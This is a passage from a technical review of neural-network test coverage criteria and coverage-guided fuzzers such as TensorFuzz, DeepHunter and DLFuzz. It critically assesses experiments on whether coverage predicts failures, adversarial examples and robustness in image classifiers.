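Only *a*₁ changes sign in the first layer, and *b*₁ changes sign too, so the two inputs cover the pair (*a*₁, *b*₁). Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that *a*₁ independently affects *b*₁, but in this example *a*₁ does not. The sum entering *b*₁, computed from the ReLU outputs, is 2*a*₁ − 7*a*₂ + *a*₃. The output of *a*₂ rose from 0 to 2 without a change of sign, which alone lowered *b*₁ by 14. Had *a*₂ stayed at 0, *b*₁ would have dropped only to 0 and kept its sign. Sign-sign coverage still counts the pair as covered because it fixes only the signs of the other conditions, rather than holding the conditions themselves fixed as MC/DC does.

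Three variants replace a change of sign with a large change of value. In value-sign coverage, the earlier layer changes in value while all its signs stay the same, and *b* changes sign. In sign-value coverage, *a* changes sign and *b* changes greatly in value but keeps its sign. In value-value coverage, neither layer's signs change. The tester has to define "large". Sun and colleagues required *b* to grow by a factor of 2 for sign-value coverage and 5 for value-value coverage, and admitted these choices were experimental.

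They then searched for pairs of inputs that satisfied the criteria. Once the sign of every neuron is fixed, a ReLU network is a linear function, so a standard solver can look for the closest input that produces the required change. On ten small MNIST networks, this method reached between 86.7% and 100% sign-sign coverage, and between 5.8% and 18.9% of the resulting test pairs were adversarial examples. However, the solver minimized the distance between the two inputs of each pair, which is itself a good way to look for adversarial examples, so the effect of the criterion can't be separated from that of the search. *DeepGauge* credits the approach with finding more defects than random testing, but on networks of at most 400 neurons.

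DeepCT, another criterion from 2018, counts combinations of neurons within a layer, according to *Themis* (2024). It is based on combinatorial testing, in which a suite must cover the possible combinations of values for small groups of settings. In the four-neuron example, there are six pairs of neurons with four on/off combinations each, which makes 24 goals. At a threshold of 0.5, inputs A and B meet 12 of them. Input C meets two more, because it activates neuron 1 without neuron 4 and leaves neurons 2 and 4 both inactive. A criterion like this could also count the face with a red nose as new coverage, which NC did not, if the nose neuron and the red neuron are in the same layer.

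### Counting only the neurons that matter to the answer

Two later criteria try to leave out neurons that have little influence on the network's answer. Both use layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the predicted label's score, dividing it among the neurons in each layer according to their contribution. Importance-driven coverage selects the most relevant neurons in one layer, groups each neuron's outputs into clusters, and counts the combinations of clusters that the tests produce.

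Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *NPC*, extended the idea to all layers with neuron path coverage, which works as follows.

1. For each training input, the tool selects the most relevant neurons in every layer until their combined relevance exceeds a set fraction of the score. These neurons form the input's critical decision path.
2. It groups the training inputs by predicted label and sorts the paths for each label into a few clusters.
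3. It merges each cluster into one typical path, keeping the neurons that occur in a large enough share of the cluster's paths.
4. It compares the path of each test with every typical path for the label that the network predicts. In each layer, the similarity is the number of neurons that the two paths share, divided by the number that occur in either.
5. It divides the scale of similarity from 0 to 1 into equal buckets and marks the bucket that the test falls into.

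If a test's path contains neurons 1 and 4 of a layer and the typical path contains 1, 2 and 4, the similarity in that layer is 2/3. Coverage is the share of buckets that the suite reaches across all labels, clusters and layers. A second version compares activation values along the path instead of which neurons it contains. Both versions use the bucketing method from surprise coverage, which measures how far a test lies from the training data.

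The paths seem to capture something about the network's decisions. When Xie and colleagues set the outputs of the neurons on an input's path to zero, the predicted label changed for 95.8% to 100% of training inputs, depending on the network. When they instead zeroed all the other neurons, which were more numerous, the label changed for 0% to 12.5%.

To test whether path coverage is useful, Xie and colleagues took suites of 1,000 correctly handled images and replaced 1% to 10% of them with images that the network got wrong. Both versions of path coverage rose more consistently than the older criteria as the share of errors grew. Importance-driven coverage was less stable, and KMNC fell on three of the five networks when the replacements were adversarial examples. Coverage could fall because the suites stayed the same size.

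They also found that path coverage correlates with how evenly a suite's predictions are spread over the labels. This is partly because of how path coverage is defined, since each label has its own share of the buckets. If there are ten labels and the network gives every test the same label, the suite can cover at most a tenth of the buckets.

### The number of goals

Finer criteria need more tests. Take a network with ten labels and two hidden layers of 100 neurons each:

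| Criterion | Calculation | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| NC, SNAC or TKNC | One per neuron | 200 |
| NBC | Two per neuron | 400 |
| Importance-driven coverage (12 neurons, 2 clusters each) | 2¹² | 4,096 |
| Sign-sign coverage between the two layers | 100 × 100 | 10,000 |
| Neuron path coverage (4 clusters per label, 200 buckets) | 10 × 4 × 2 × 200 | 16,000 |
| On/off combinations of two neurons in a layer | 2 × 4,950 × 4 | 39,600 |
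| KMNC (*k* = 1,000) | 200 × 1,000 | 200,000 |
| TKNP (*k* = 2) | 4,950 × 4,950 | 24.5 million |
| Every pattern of signs | Up to 2²⁰⁰ | About 10⁶⁰ |

The last row is safety coverage, an earlier proposal. Sun and colleagues compare it to path coverage for programs and consider it intractable. To reduce the computation their own criterion needs, they tried keeping only the ten connections with the largest weights into each neuron, which would leave 1,000 goals in this network. Coverage and the share of adversarial examples stayed about the same. Sign-sign coverage also takes extra computation because a tool has to examine pairs of tests, and 10,000 tests make almost 50 million pairs.

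Some of the criteria subsume others, although, as with code coverage, a stronger criterion does not guarantee a better test suite. Sun and colleagues proved that full sign-sign coverage guarantees full NC at a threshold of 0, because a neuron that changes sign between two tests must be active in one of them. Safety coverage subsumes sign-sign coverage. Full NBC guarantees full SNAC because NBC includes the upper corners that SNAC measures. KMNC and NBC are independent, since KMNC counts outputs inside the training range and NBC counts those outside it.

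### The DNNCov comparison

Usman and colleagues built a tool, DNNCov, to compare NC, KMNC, TKNC, NBC, SNAC and the four MC/DC variants on the same networks. Using several thresholds and values of *k*, they compared 14 settings. They kept the size of the test suites fixed, which the *DeepGauge* team had not done, and changed the contents in three ways.

| Experiment on MNIST | Change between suites | Settings in which coverage responded |
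|---|---|---|
| Functional diversity, 800 images | From one digit to all ten | 11 of 14 |
| Adversarial examples, 1,000 images | From 0% to 10% adversarial | 10 of 14 |
| Poisoned images, 1,000 images | From 0% to 10% poisoned | 5 of 14 |

The poisoned images test for a backdoor. The researchers added a white square to the corner of 600 training images so that the network learned to label any image with the square as a 7. A useful criterion ought to rise when the suite includes images that trigger this fault. KMNC, NBC and SNAC did. No setting of NC or MC/DC did, and some of them fell. (The fifth setting that rose was one for TKNC, but DNNCov's TKNC values are doubtful. They fall sharply as *k* grows, which the definition rules out.)

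Usman and colleagues concluded that many of the criteria are insensitive to functional diversity and to defects. Their counts support this for the poisoned images, but less so for diversity, since 11 of the 14 settings scored highest on the suite with all ten digits. The other three settings had the same coverage on every suite, 100% for NC with a threshold of 0 and 0% for both sign-sign and sign-value coverage.

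Even the positive results are hard to interpret. Usman and colleagues and Xie and colleagues both divided each change in coverage by the difference between the largest and smallest changes for that setting, so a rise of a tenth of a percentage point can look the same as a rise of ten points. A tester choosing between two suites would need to know whether the difference is larger than the ordinary variation between random samples. In the adversarial experiment, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 88.5% as the share of adversarial images grew, so a tester with labels would have seen the problem without measuring coverage. Coverage has an advantage mainly where labels are missing, for instance in deciding which unlabelled images to examine first. *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing* (2023) reports that coverage criteria of this kind were neither effective nor efficient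 for ordering tests, although it was arguing for a competing method.

DNNCov also records how many tests meet each goal, which can reveal differences that don't appear in the coverage percentage. Value-value coverage was 100% for both the clean suite and the suite with 10% adversarial images, but the average number of test pairs covering each goal rose from about 35,200 to 44,300.

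## Fuzzers that use neuron activations as feedback, 2018 to 2019

Coverage can help a fuzzer choose its next input, as it does for ordinary code, even if it is a poor measure of the quality of a finished test suite. In 2018, several groups tried this with neural networks by rebuilding AFL's loop around neuron activations, beginning with Odena and Goodfellow's *TensorFuzz*.

Two other fuzzers followed the same year. Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *DLFuzz*, combined the loop with an adversarial attack, and *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced DeepHunter. All three replaced every part of the loop:

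| Part of the loop | AFL | TensorFuzz | DeepHunter | DLFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Files | Valid images or text | Images | Images |
| Mutation | Bit flips and block edits | Random noise or character edits | Photographic and geometric changes | Small steps along a gradient |
| Reason to keep an input | New edge or hit-count range | Activations far from all stored ones | Higher value on a chosen criterion | Higher neuron coverage |
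| Oracle | Crash or hang | A property the user specifies | Changed label | Changed label |

Papers on such tools often claim that the tool finds failures and that it does so because of coverage feedback. The failures alone do not support the second claim, because a network will mislabel some mutated images even if the fuzzer ignores coverage. Testing the second claim requires an unguided baseline, which is a run with the same seeds, mutations, oracle and budget that does not use coverage to decide which inputs to keep.

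### TensorFuzz and its distance threshold

TensorFuzz works as follows.

1. The user supplies seeds and an objective function, which checks the network's output for some unwanted property. The seeds must be valid inputs, such as images of the right size or text that uses only characters from the training data.
2. The fuzzer picks a stored input, with a strong preference for recent ones. The chance of picking an input is proportional to e^*t*, where *t* is the time at which the fuzzer stored it. If it stored its inputs one time unit apart, the newest has about a 63% chance and the one before it 23%.
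3. It mutates the input. For images, it adds random noise, and the user can limit how far any pixel may drift from the original seed. For text, it deletes, inserts or replaces a character at random.
4. It runs the network on a batch of mutated inputs and reads out some of the activations. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from the logits alone, which are the raw scores that the network converts into label probabilities.
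5. It looks up the stored activation vector nearest to the new one. If the distance between them exceeds a set threshold *L*, it adds the new input to the corpus.
6. If the output meets the objective function, it saves the input as a test case. Then it returns to step 2.

Odena and Goodfellow considered the existing neuron criteria but rejected them for this purpose. They cited a result from Sun and colleagues that 25 random MNIST images bring neuron coverage (NC) close to 100%, after which it can no longer guide a search. They wanted a measure that takes little compute, works on any architecture, is hard to exhaust and rewards partial progress.

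The threshold in step 5 groups inputs, as a branch does in a program. A branch sorts inputs into two groups, and the fuzzer ignores differences between inputs in the same group. Activations vary continuously, so almost every input produces a new vector, and a fuzzer that kept every new vector would keep nearly every input and have no guidance. With the threshold, the fuzzer treats an input as a repeat if its activations lie within *L* of a stored vector.

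For the three inputs in the NC example, the Euclidean distances between activation vectors are 1.01 for A and B, 0.71 for B and C, and 0.30 for A and C. If *L* is 0.5 and the inputs arrive in alphabetical order, the fuzzer keeps A and B and rejects C as too close to A. If *L* is 0.2, it keeps all three. If *L* is 0.8, the result depends on the order. The fuzzer keeps A and B if A arrives first, but only C if C arrives first. The number of stored inputs is therefore not a coverage criterion in the sense that Kim and colleagues require, and it has no known maximum from which to compute a percentage. It can still be used in a search, which only requires deciding whether each input is worth keeping.

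A new branch in a program usually means new logic, but a large distance between activations does not show that a network is working differently. Making an image brighter might change the activations a lot without changing how the network reaches its answer, while a much smaller change might move an input across the boundary between two labels. Whether searching for distant activations helps a fuzzer find failures depends on the kind of failure.

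### TensorFuzz against random search

Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with random search on three networks:

| Failure sought | TensorFuzz | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error in a digit classifier | Found in 10 of 10 runs | Found in 0 of 10 runs |
| Disagreement with a 16-bit copy | Found for about 70% of seeds | None found |
| Words from a list of ten banned words | 6 produced | 1 produced |
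| The same word many times in a row | Found | Found |

The numerical error was NaN ("not a number"), the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation such as zero divided by zero. NaN is the closest thing a neural network has to a crash because it is always an error. To make such errors possible, Odena and Goodfellow deliberately used a badly written loss function. The trained network was 98% accurate on validation images, and no image in MNIST triggered the error. Random search had not triggered it after 100,000 samples.

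Distance may be especially useful for finding this failure. Loss functions of this kind take the logarithm of a probability, and the logarithm becomes infinite if the probability rounds to zero, as happens when the logits are extreme. A fuzzer that searches for logits far from those already recorded will tend to find extreme ones.

The second experiment tested quantization, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits to make it smaller and faster. Odena and Goodfellow reduced a digit classifier from 32 bits to 16, and the two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer then searched for images that the two versions classified differently, keeping every pixel within 0.4 of its original value so that most images would still clearly show the same digit. It used only the 32-bit model's activations as feedback. For comparison, random search was given the same number of mutations.

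The last TensorFuzz experiment tested a small language model trained on Shakespeare. TensorFuzz mutated the opening text, used the model's internal state after processing that text as feedback, and checked the continuation for repeated or banned words. The experiment compared one 24-hour run with this feedback to one without it. Both runs produced repeated words, so the feedback made a difference only for banned words.

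These comparisons are better evidence for the feedback than most later fuzzers offered, but they do not rule out another explanation for TensorFuzz's advantage. TensorFuzz mutates inputs that it has already mutated and selects recent ones more often, so noise builds up over long chains of mutations. Odena and Goodfellow do not say whether their random search also built on its own mutants. If it always started again from the seeds, its images would have stayed much closer to them, and TensorFuzz may have done better because its inputs moved further from the seeds, not because the feedback selected better inputs to mutate. A comparison with a fuzzer that kept the same number of mutants at random would separate these two explanations.

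They also argued that gradient methods might not help find NaNs, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to being NaN. This argument does not apply to quantization, where a tool could follow the gradient of the difference between the two models' outputs, much as DeepXplore does.

In a later version of *TensorFuzz*, Odena, Olsson and colleagues (2019) added property-based testing, in which a tester states a property that a function should have and the tool generates inputs to check it. They used the tool to find broken loss functions in popular GitHub repositories. These were mistakes in programmers' code rather than in what a network had learned.

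### DeepHunter

DeepHunter's mutations imitate the ways photographs vary. According to Yan and colleagues, it can change an image's contrast, brightness, blur or noise, and can shift, scale, shear or rotate the image. To preserve what the image shows, DeepHunter discards a result if any pixel value differs from the original by more than a set limit.

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) selects batches of seeds, favouring those it has fuzzed less often, whereas TensorFuzz concentrates on its newest inputs. The paper compared four selection strategies and found that diversity among the selected seeds generally mattered more than recency, both for raising coverage and for finding defects.

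The user picks the coverage criterion that provides the feedback. The 2018 version offered six criteria, including NC and some from *DeepGauge*, and the 2019 version offered five. The choice determines how selective the fuzzer is. With NC, the fuzzer soon stops finding inputs to keep, and with *k*-multisection coverage over thousands of sections, it keeps nearly every input, so in both cases the feedback provides little guidance.

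Xie and colleagues reported that DeepHunter outperformed TensorFuzz and DeepTest in coverage and in the number and diversity of defects found. In the abstract for the conference programme, they wrote that DeepHunter found four times as many defects as TensorFuzz among those caused by quantizing MobileNet, a compact image classifier. For that comparison, DeepHunter used criteria that count activations outside the training range. They also wrote that 98% of mutated images kept their meaning. In the published abstract, they changed this to "up to 98%" and dropped the fourfold figure.

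Even when 98% of the generated images still show the original object, many reported failures can be false alarms, because a network is more likely to mislabel a badly distorted image than an ordinary one. If a fuzzer makes 10,000 images, 200 of which no longer show the original object, and the network's label changes on 500 images, including all 200, then 40% of the reported failures are false alarms. Yan and colleagues also found that coverage-guided tools usually make larger and more visible changes than gradient-based attacks such as PGD.

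The 2018 paper reports no unguided run. The 2019 comparisons with TensorFuzz and DeepTest do not fill the gap, since the tools differ in their mutations and seed selection as well as in their feedback, and any of these could explain a lead in defects. Nor does higher coverage count for much against TensorFuzz, which was not trying to raise those criteria. (*Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* describes TensorFuzz's feedback as basic neuron coverage, but TensorFuzz measures distances between activation vectors.)

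### DLFuzz and DeepConcolic

DLFuzz needs only one model, unlike DeepXplore, and it treats any change of label after a tiny change to the image as an error. It computes its mutations by gradient ascent on the score

score(*x*) = Σ *P*ᵢ(*x*) − *P*꜀(*x*) + λ · Σ *n*ⱼ(*x*)

where *P*꜀ is the probability of the original label, the *P*ᵢ are the probabilities of the next most likely labels (four by default), and the *n*ⱼ are the outputs of ten target neurons. The first two terms are an adversarial attack in themselves, since they push the image towards a wrong label. Only the last term concerns coverage. DLFuzz keeps a mutated image as a seed if it raises NC enough and stays very close to the original.

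Guo and colleagues ran DLFuzz and DeepXplore on six networks, with 20 seed images for each network. On average, DLFuzz found 339% more adversarial inputs with 90% smaller changes, and its neuron coverage was 2.9% higher. The team inspected all 366 images DLFuzz generated and found none that had changed in meaning. DLFuzz found more inputs partly because it can return several per seed, whereas DeepXplore stops at its first success with each seed. DeepXplore could therefore find at most 20 inputs per network, and it reached that limit on the MNIST networks.

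The experiment had no run with λ = 0, so it cannot separate the effect of the coverage term from that of the attack. The DeepXplore paper did include such a test, and in that test the coverage term reduced the number of disagreements.

DLFuzz's results are also weak evidence that the choice of target neurons matters little. Guo and colleagues tried one rule that picks the neurons earlier tests activated most often and another that picks those activated least often. Both raised NC by similar amounts, and the first did slightly better. If the tool gained coverage mainly by targeting neglected neurons, the second rule should have done better.

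*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced DeepConcolic, which computes inputs for particular coverage goals instead of waiting for a random mutation to meet them. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". According to Huang and colleagues, the tool writes the coverage criteria as formulas, runs the network on concrete inputs, and ranks the unmet goals. It then uses symbolic analysis to look for an input that meets a highly ranked goal. For example, to raise a neuron's output from 0.4 to above 0.5, the tool can hold the on/off pattern of the other ReLU neurons fixed and solve for the change to the input. For large models, the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a search that starts from an adversarial perturbation and refines it with gradients and binary search.

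The paper's main results are high coverage and a significant number of adversarial examples. As with Sun and colleagues' solver, the adversarial examples could be a by-product of searching close to correctly labelled images. An unguided version is harder to define than for a fuzzer, because the solver needs a coverage goal to work towards. A fair alternative would be to search directly for the nearest image with a different label, using the same computing time.

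### Guidance by loss instead of coverage

Comparing neuron feedback with other kinds of feedback can show whether it helps a fuzzer find valuable tests. In *RobOT*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021) built a fuzzer guided by the loss. They judged tests by how much retraining on them improved the network's robustness, which they measured as accuracy on adversarial examples from PGD and FGSM, a simpler gradient-based attack.

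Their fuzzer, FOL-Fuzz, uses almost the same score as DLFuzz, but replaces the target neurons with the first-order loss (FOL):

FOL(*x*) = ε · ‖gradient of the loss at *x*‖

Here ε is the largest change allowed to the seed. The gradient shrinks towards zero where the loss levels off, so a very small FOL suggests that the image is already close to the worst case in its neighbourhood. FOL-Fuzz keeps images whose FOL is either higher than any so far or almost zero, to collect both weak and strong adversarial examples.

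Wang and colleagues compared it with ADAPT, a coverage-guided tool that adjusts how it picks target neurons during a run. The table gives the results after 20 minutes each on MNIST and on images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10).

| Dataset | Tests, FOL-Fuzz | Tests, ADAPT | Robustness gain, FOL-Fuzz | Robustness gain, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
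| MNIST | 7,226 | 8,943 | 68.0% | 54.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18,527 | 21,872 | 69.0% | 27.2% |
| SVHN | 24,864 | 33,692 | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 6,947 | 27.4% | 20.5% |

ADAPT produced more failing tests than FOL-Fuzz on every dataset, but retraining on them helped less. Wang and colleagues observed that ADAPT tends to generate many tests around one seed as it tries to raise coverage. FOL-Fuzz's lead after retraining averages 17 percentage points, but only about 9 points without Fashion-MNIST.

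The number of failures was also a poor guide in another of their experiments. They retrained networks on selected tests from three coverage-guided tools. DLFuzz's tests improved robustness by 31% on average, compared with 48% for DeepXplore's, although Guo and colleagues had reported that DLFuzz found far more adversarial inputs.

However, the measure of robustness favours FOL-Fuzz, because PGD and FGSM also search for images with a high loss. When Wang and colleagues retrained networks on examples from those two attacks, they scored an average of 19 to 26 percentage points lower on tests from the coverage-guided tools than on fresh attacks. Retraining can therefore make a network robust to one kind of altered image but leave it vulnerable to another.

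In *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2022) presented DeepSensor, a fuzzer that still counts activated neurons, but only those that contribute most to changes in the loss caused by adding noise to the input. They reported that it found about 1.2 times as many errors from adversarial inputs as earlier tools.

RobOT's comparison gave FOL-Fuzz and ADAPT the same running time but not the same mutations, because they are separate tools. DLFuzz would have been a closer match for FOL-Fuzz, since their scores differ mainly in the last term. Wang and colleagues also did not run either fuzzer without its feedback, so their result favours loss over coverage as a guide but does not show whether coverage is better than no guide.

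## Experiments that compared neuron coverage with failures and robustness, 2019 to 2022

Between 2019 and 2022, five teams tested whether neuron coverage (NC) and its finer-grained successors predict failures or robustness. Their results were mostly negative, but they tested different claims, since some compared test suites and others compared networks. The comparisons of test suites are directly relevant to test adequacy, much more so than the comparisons of networks.

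### Failures in suites of equal size

*DeepGauge* showed that adding adversarial examples to a test suite raises its coverage, but did not check whether adding ordinary images would do the same. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (2020) checked this. It is by Chen, Yan and colleagues (not the Chen who studied code coverage and real faults in Java programs). They started with half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which gave a *k*-multisection coverage (KMNC) of 58.5% on the network ResNet-20. Adding 5,000 Carlini–Wagner adversarial examples raised KMNC to 63.8%, while adding the other 5,000 ordinary images instead raised it to 64.5%. On this network, the increase in suite size was enough to explain the whole rise.

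Their main experiment therefore held size fixed. It covered nine networks: six image classifiers, two steering models and a speech recognizer. The team followed the same steps for each network.

1. They used an attack to generate as many adversarial inputs as there were original test inputs.
2. They picked a random mixing ratio and filled a suite with original and adversarial inputs in that ratio.
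3. They repeated this until they had 500 suites of each size (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs) for each attack.
4. They correlated the suites' coverage with the share of adversarial inputs and, separately, with the share of inputs that the network got wrong.

The two shares differ because some attacks fail and networks mislabel some ordinary inputs. For the second comparison, the team also built suites from ordinary inputs alone so that the result would not depend entirely on attacks.

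Chen and colleagues tested NC and four of the *DeepGauge* criteria: KMNC, top-*k* neuron coverage (TKNC), neuron boundary coverage (NBC) and strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC). In general, none of the five had even a moderate positive correlation with either share. SNAC, which counts neurons activated above their training range, performed best. They left sign-sign coverage and its variants out of the main study because these take too long to compute on large networks.

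The positive result was for surprise coverage. This metric measures how far each test's activations are from those of the training data, divides the range of distances into sections, and counts the sections that the suite reaches. One version, likelihood-based surprise coverage (LSC), had a moderate to extremely strong correlation with the two shares on more than half of the nine networks. Chen and colleagues concluded that comparing tests with the training data is more promising than counting neurons.

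There are also reasons to be cautious about LSC. Attacks often produce unusual activations, which LSC rewards, so it may partly be detecting attacks. The tester also has to choose a layer and set the ends of the range, and there was no published guidance for either choice. On the advice of LSC's inventors, the team set the ends to the smallest and largest values among all the test inputs, which makes a suite's score depend on inputs outside the suite. The team described LSC's performance as unstable.

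### Raising coverage inside an attack

The suites in that experiment differed in coverage because of how the team had mixed them. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, instead raised NC on purpose. They did this by adding a regularizer, an extra penalty term, to two existing attacks, Carlini–Wagner and PGD. With the regularizer, the Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the change δ to an image *x* that minimizes

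α · loss(*x* + δ) + ‖δ‖ + λ · Σ KL(activations in layer *l*, uniform)

where the sum runs over the targeted layers. The loss here is one that falls as the network moves towards a wrong answer, and ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if all the neurons in a layer are equally active, and it grows as a few of them dominate.

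Input A in the earlier four-neuron example gives outputs of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0.6. These are 56%, 6%, 0% and 38% of their total, which gives a penalty of 0.52. If all four neurons had an output of 0.4, the penalty would be zero. Minimizing the penalty therefore tends to raise the outputs of inactive neurons and lower those of the most active ones.

This usually raised NC. Averaged over the eight networks, NC rose by 16 to 23% of its original value at thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.75. It rose by only 5% at a threshold of 0, where several networks had started above 95% and had little room to increase. On one of the two steering networks, NC at a threshold of 0.75 fell by 16% on average, probably because the regularizer had flattened the strongest activations.

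Harel-Canada and colleagues generated 2,095 test suites by varying the network, attack, target layer and value of λ. Each suite began as 100 images, with the same number from each class. They measured three properties of the altered images.

- **Defect detection** is the share of altered images that the network gets wrong. For steering networks, the team divided the angles into 25 intervals of 2° and treated each interval as a label.
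- **Naturalness** is how realistic the images look, according to two scores from research on image generators. The Inception Score is high if a separate network recognizes each image clearly and the set contains many kinds of object. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is low if the altered images have similar features to the originals. The team left out MNIST, because both scores rely on the structure of natural photographs.
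- **Output impartiality** is how evenly the network's answers are spread over the labels. The team used Pielou's evenness, a measure of biodiversity, which is −Σ *p* log *p* / log *C*, where *p* is the share of answers with a given label and *C* is the number of labels. It is 1 if all labels are equally common and 0 if every answer is the same. With ten labels and all the answers split equally between two of them, it is 0.30.

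The study computed 64 correlations between neuron coverage (NC) and each property. For defect detection, for example, it computed one for each combination of eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds. A correlation counted as strong if its absolute value exceeded 0.7.

| Property | Strong, higher NC better | Strong, higher NC worse | Any strength, higher NC worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 | 1 | 33 |
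| Naturalness | 1 | 10 | 44 |
| Output impartiality | 3 | 1 | 21 |

The paper's summary compares strong favourable results (first column) with unfavourable results of any strength (last column). The middle column, counted from the correlations listed in the paper, allows a fairer comparison.

Naturalness is the only property whose correlation with neuron coverage had a clear direction. Higher coverage went with less natural images in 44 of 64 cases, and ten of those correlations were strong. However, more than half of the PGD results were not statistically significant. Harel-Canada and colleagues attribute this to PGD's limit on how much an image can change, which leaves little variation to measure.

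The correlations between neuron coverage (NC) and defect detection had no consistent direction. Of the 19 with an absolute value of at least 0.3, 9 were positive and 10 were negative. ResNet-56 had five positive correlations above 0.5, while seven of the eight correlations for a small MNIST network with five hidden layers were negative. These results rule out NC as a general predictor of failures, but they don't establish that raising NC usually reduces failures.

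The evidence on output impartiality is weaker still, since 39 of the 64 correlations were positive. The claim that raising NC skews a network's answers depends largely on a separate demonstration, in which the team altered 300 MNIST images, 30 of each digit, to raise NC by about 40%. The network then labelled 45% of them as 8, the digit whose ordinary images tended to have the highest NC. A generator can therefore raise NC by pushing images towards whichever class activates the most neurons, but the correlations are not evidence that this usually happens.

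Without the regularizer, the attacks fooled the networks 65% of the time on average, and this fell to 53% at λ = 1 and 35% at λ = 100,000. The attack has to satisfy several aims at once, so giving more weight to one reduces the relative weight of the others. A penalty unrelated to coverage might therefore also have reduced the success rate, but the paper reports no run with such a penalty. DeepXplore's results with and without its coverage term are ambiguous for the same reason.

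To check their method, the team ran the public code for DeepXplore and DeepTest. Neuron coverage had no strong, favourable correlation with any of the three properties for DeepXplore, and only one for DeepTest, with output impartiality. Many of the driving scenes that the two tools produced were completely white but kept their original steering angle as the right answer. Nobody could infer an angle from a white image, so a failure on one is not evidence of a fault in the network.

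Harel-Canada and colleagues say that they found a lack of correlation, not causation, and that they do not call NC useless. They warn against using it as the goal of test generation, because a tool designed only to raise NC may sacrifice other properties. They are less careful elsewhere in the paper, including in the abstract, where they write that higher coverage "leads to" fewer defects detected.

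### Coverage and the robustness of networks

If coverage identifies useful tests, retraining a network on a high-coverage test suite should make it more robust, meaning that small changes to an image are less likely to change the network's answer.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, studied how coverage relates to robustness in 100 networks. They trained 25 networks on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and attacked each with three methods. They then retrained each network separately on the successful adversarial examples from each method, producing 75 more networks. Training the networks, attacking them and computing all the measures took over 6,100 hours on GPUs.

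Robustness was measured in two ways that do not depend on a particular attack. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest change to an image that could alter the label the network gives it, so a higher score indicates a more robust network. The Lipschitz constant bounds how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input, so a lower value indicates a more robust network.

NC correlated weakly and negatively with the CLEVER score (Kendall's τ between −0.16 and −0.29) and did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant. None of the other seven coverage measures correlated significantly with robustness on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the only significant positive correlation was a weak one between SNAC and the CLEVER score.

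Dong and colleagues computed coverage for every network on the same standard test set, so coverage differed only because the networks differed. The result means that a network on which a standard test set reaches high coverage is not necessarily robust, but it does not show whether a test suite with higher coverage tests a given network better.

In a more relevant comparison, they correlated the change in coverage from adding adversarial examples to the test set with the change in robustness after retraining. They found no relationship for any criterion, except for a negative correlation between the change in TKNC and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. Greater robustness on CIFAR-10 correlated instead with how well the retrained network preserved the behaviour of the original. Correlations for networks in the GoogLeNet family, which have wide layers, were often the opposite of those for the LeNet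 and VGG families.

Yan and colleagues generated a large pool of adversarial examples for eight networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or SVHN. They added the 250 images that raised coverage most to each network's training set, and repeated this until they had added 2,500. They retrained the network on each enlarged set and evaluated it with eleven measures, including how often adversarial examples fooled it and how much an image had to be changed to fool it.

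Coverage rose at every step, but none of the eleven measures improved steadily. Across all the networks, no coverage criterion had a correlation above 0.4 in absolute value with any of these measures. The experiment was a limited test of coverage's effect, because 2,500 images are about 4% of the MNIST training set. On LeNet-1, the original training data already gave 100% NC at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3, and some other criteria started above 98%. Pooling networks with different architectures could also hide a relationship within one of them, as the GoogLeNet results suggest.

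The experiment also did not include a comparison with adversarial examples that leave coverage unchanged. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, a 2022 replication by Yang and colleagues, added this comparison. The replication used the fuzzer DeepHunter and a loop closer to real development.

1. They split the training set into parts and applied DeepHunter's random transformations to the images in one part.
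2. They kept the images that the current network got wrong and that raised its coverage.
3. They retrained the network with those images added, then returned to step 1 with the new network and the next part.

They then repeated the process with the opposite rule in step 2, keeping only misclassified images that left coverage unchanged. Both runs used the same tool, transformations and test for failure, so the only intended difference was how each kept image affected coverage. This comes close to the unguided baseline that most of the papers on fuzzers lacked.

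The networks retrained on coverage-raising images were not significantly better on any of the eleven measures, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. The paper does not report the size of the differences, and two of the p-values were 0.079, so the experiment may have missed a small benefit. Still, coverage should have had a visible effect here if it was a good way to select images for retraining.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the original experiment with a larger network, ResNet-56, and another dataset, EuroSAT, which has higher-resolution satellite images. They confirmed that robustness does not improve steadily as coverage rises.

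### Coverage-guided tests against gradient-based attacks

Yan and colleagues also compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided generator, with PGD, a gradient-based attack, using each to generate 1,000 images per network. The networks misclassified 61.7% to 94.4% of DeepHunter's images, depending on the network, and 88.7% to 100% of PGD's. Only VGG-16 misclassified more of DeepHunter's images (94.4%) than of PGD's (88.7%).

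PGD's largest change to any pixel, averaged over the images, was about a third of DeepHunter's on MNIST and about a hundredth on CIFAR-10. This measure is unfair to DeepHunter, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, because rotating or shifting a picture changes many pixels completely without changing what it shows.

A further test used gradient-based attacks modified to limit the change in coverage. These attacks still succeeded almost every time on all the networks and datasets. A search for failures therefore does not need to raise coverage, and a suite full of failing inputs can have almost the same coverage as one without them.

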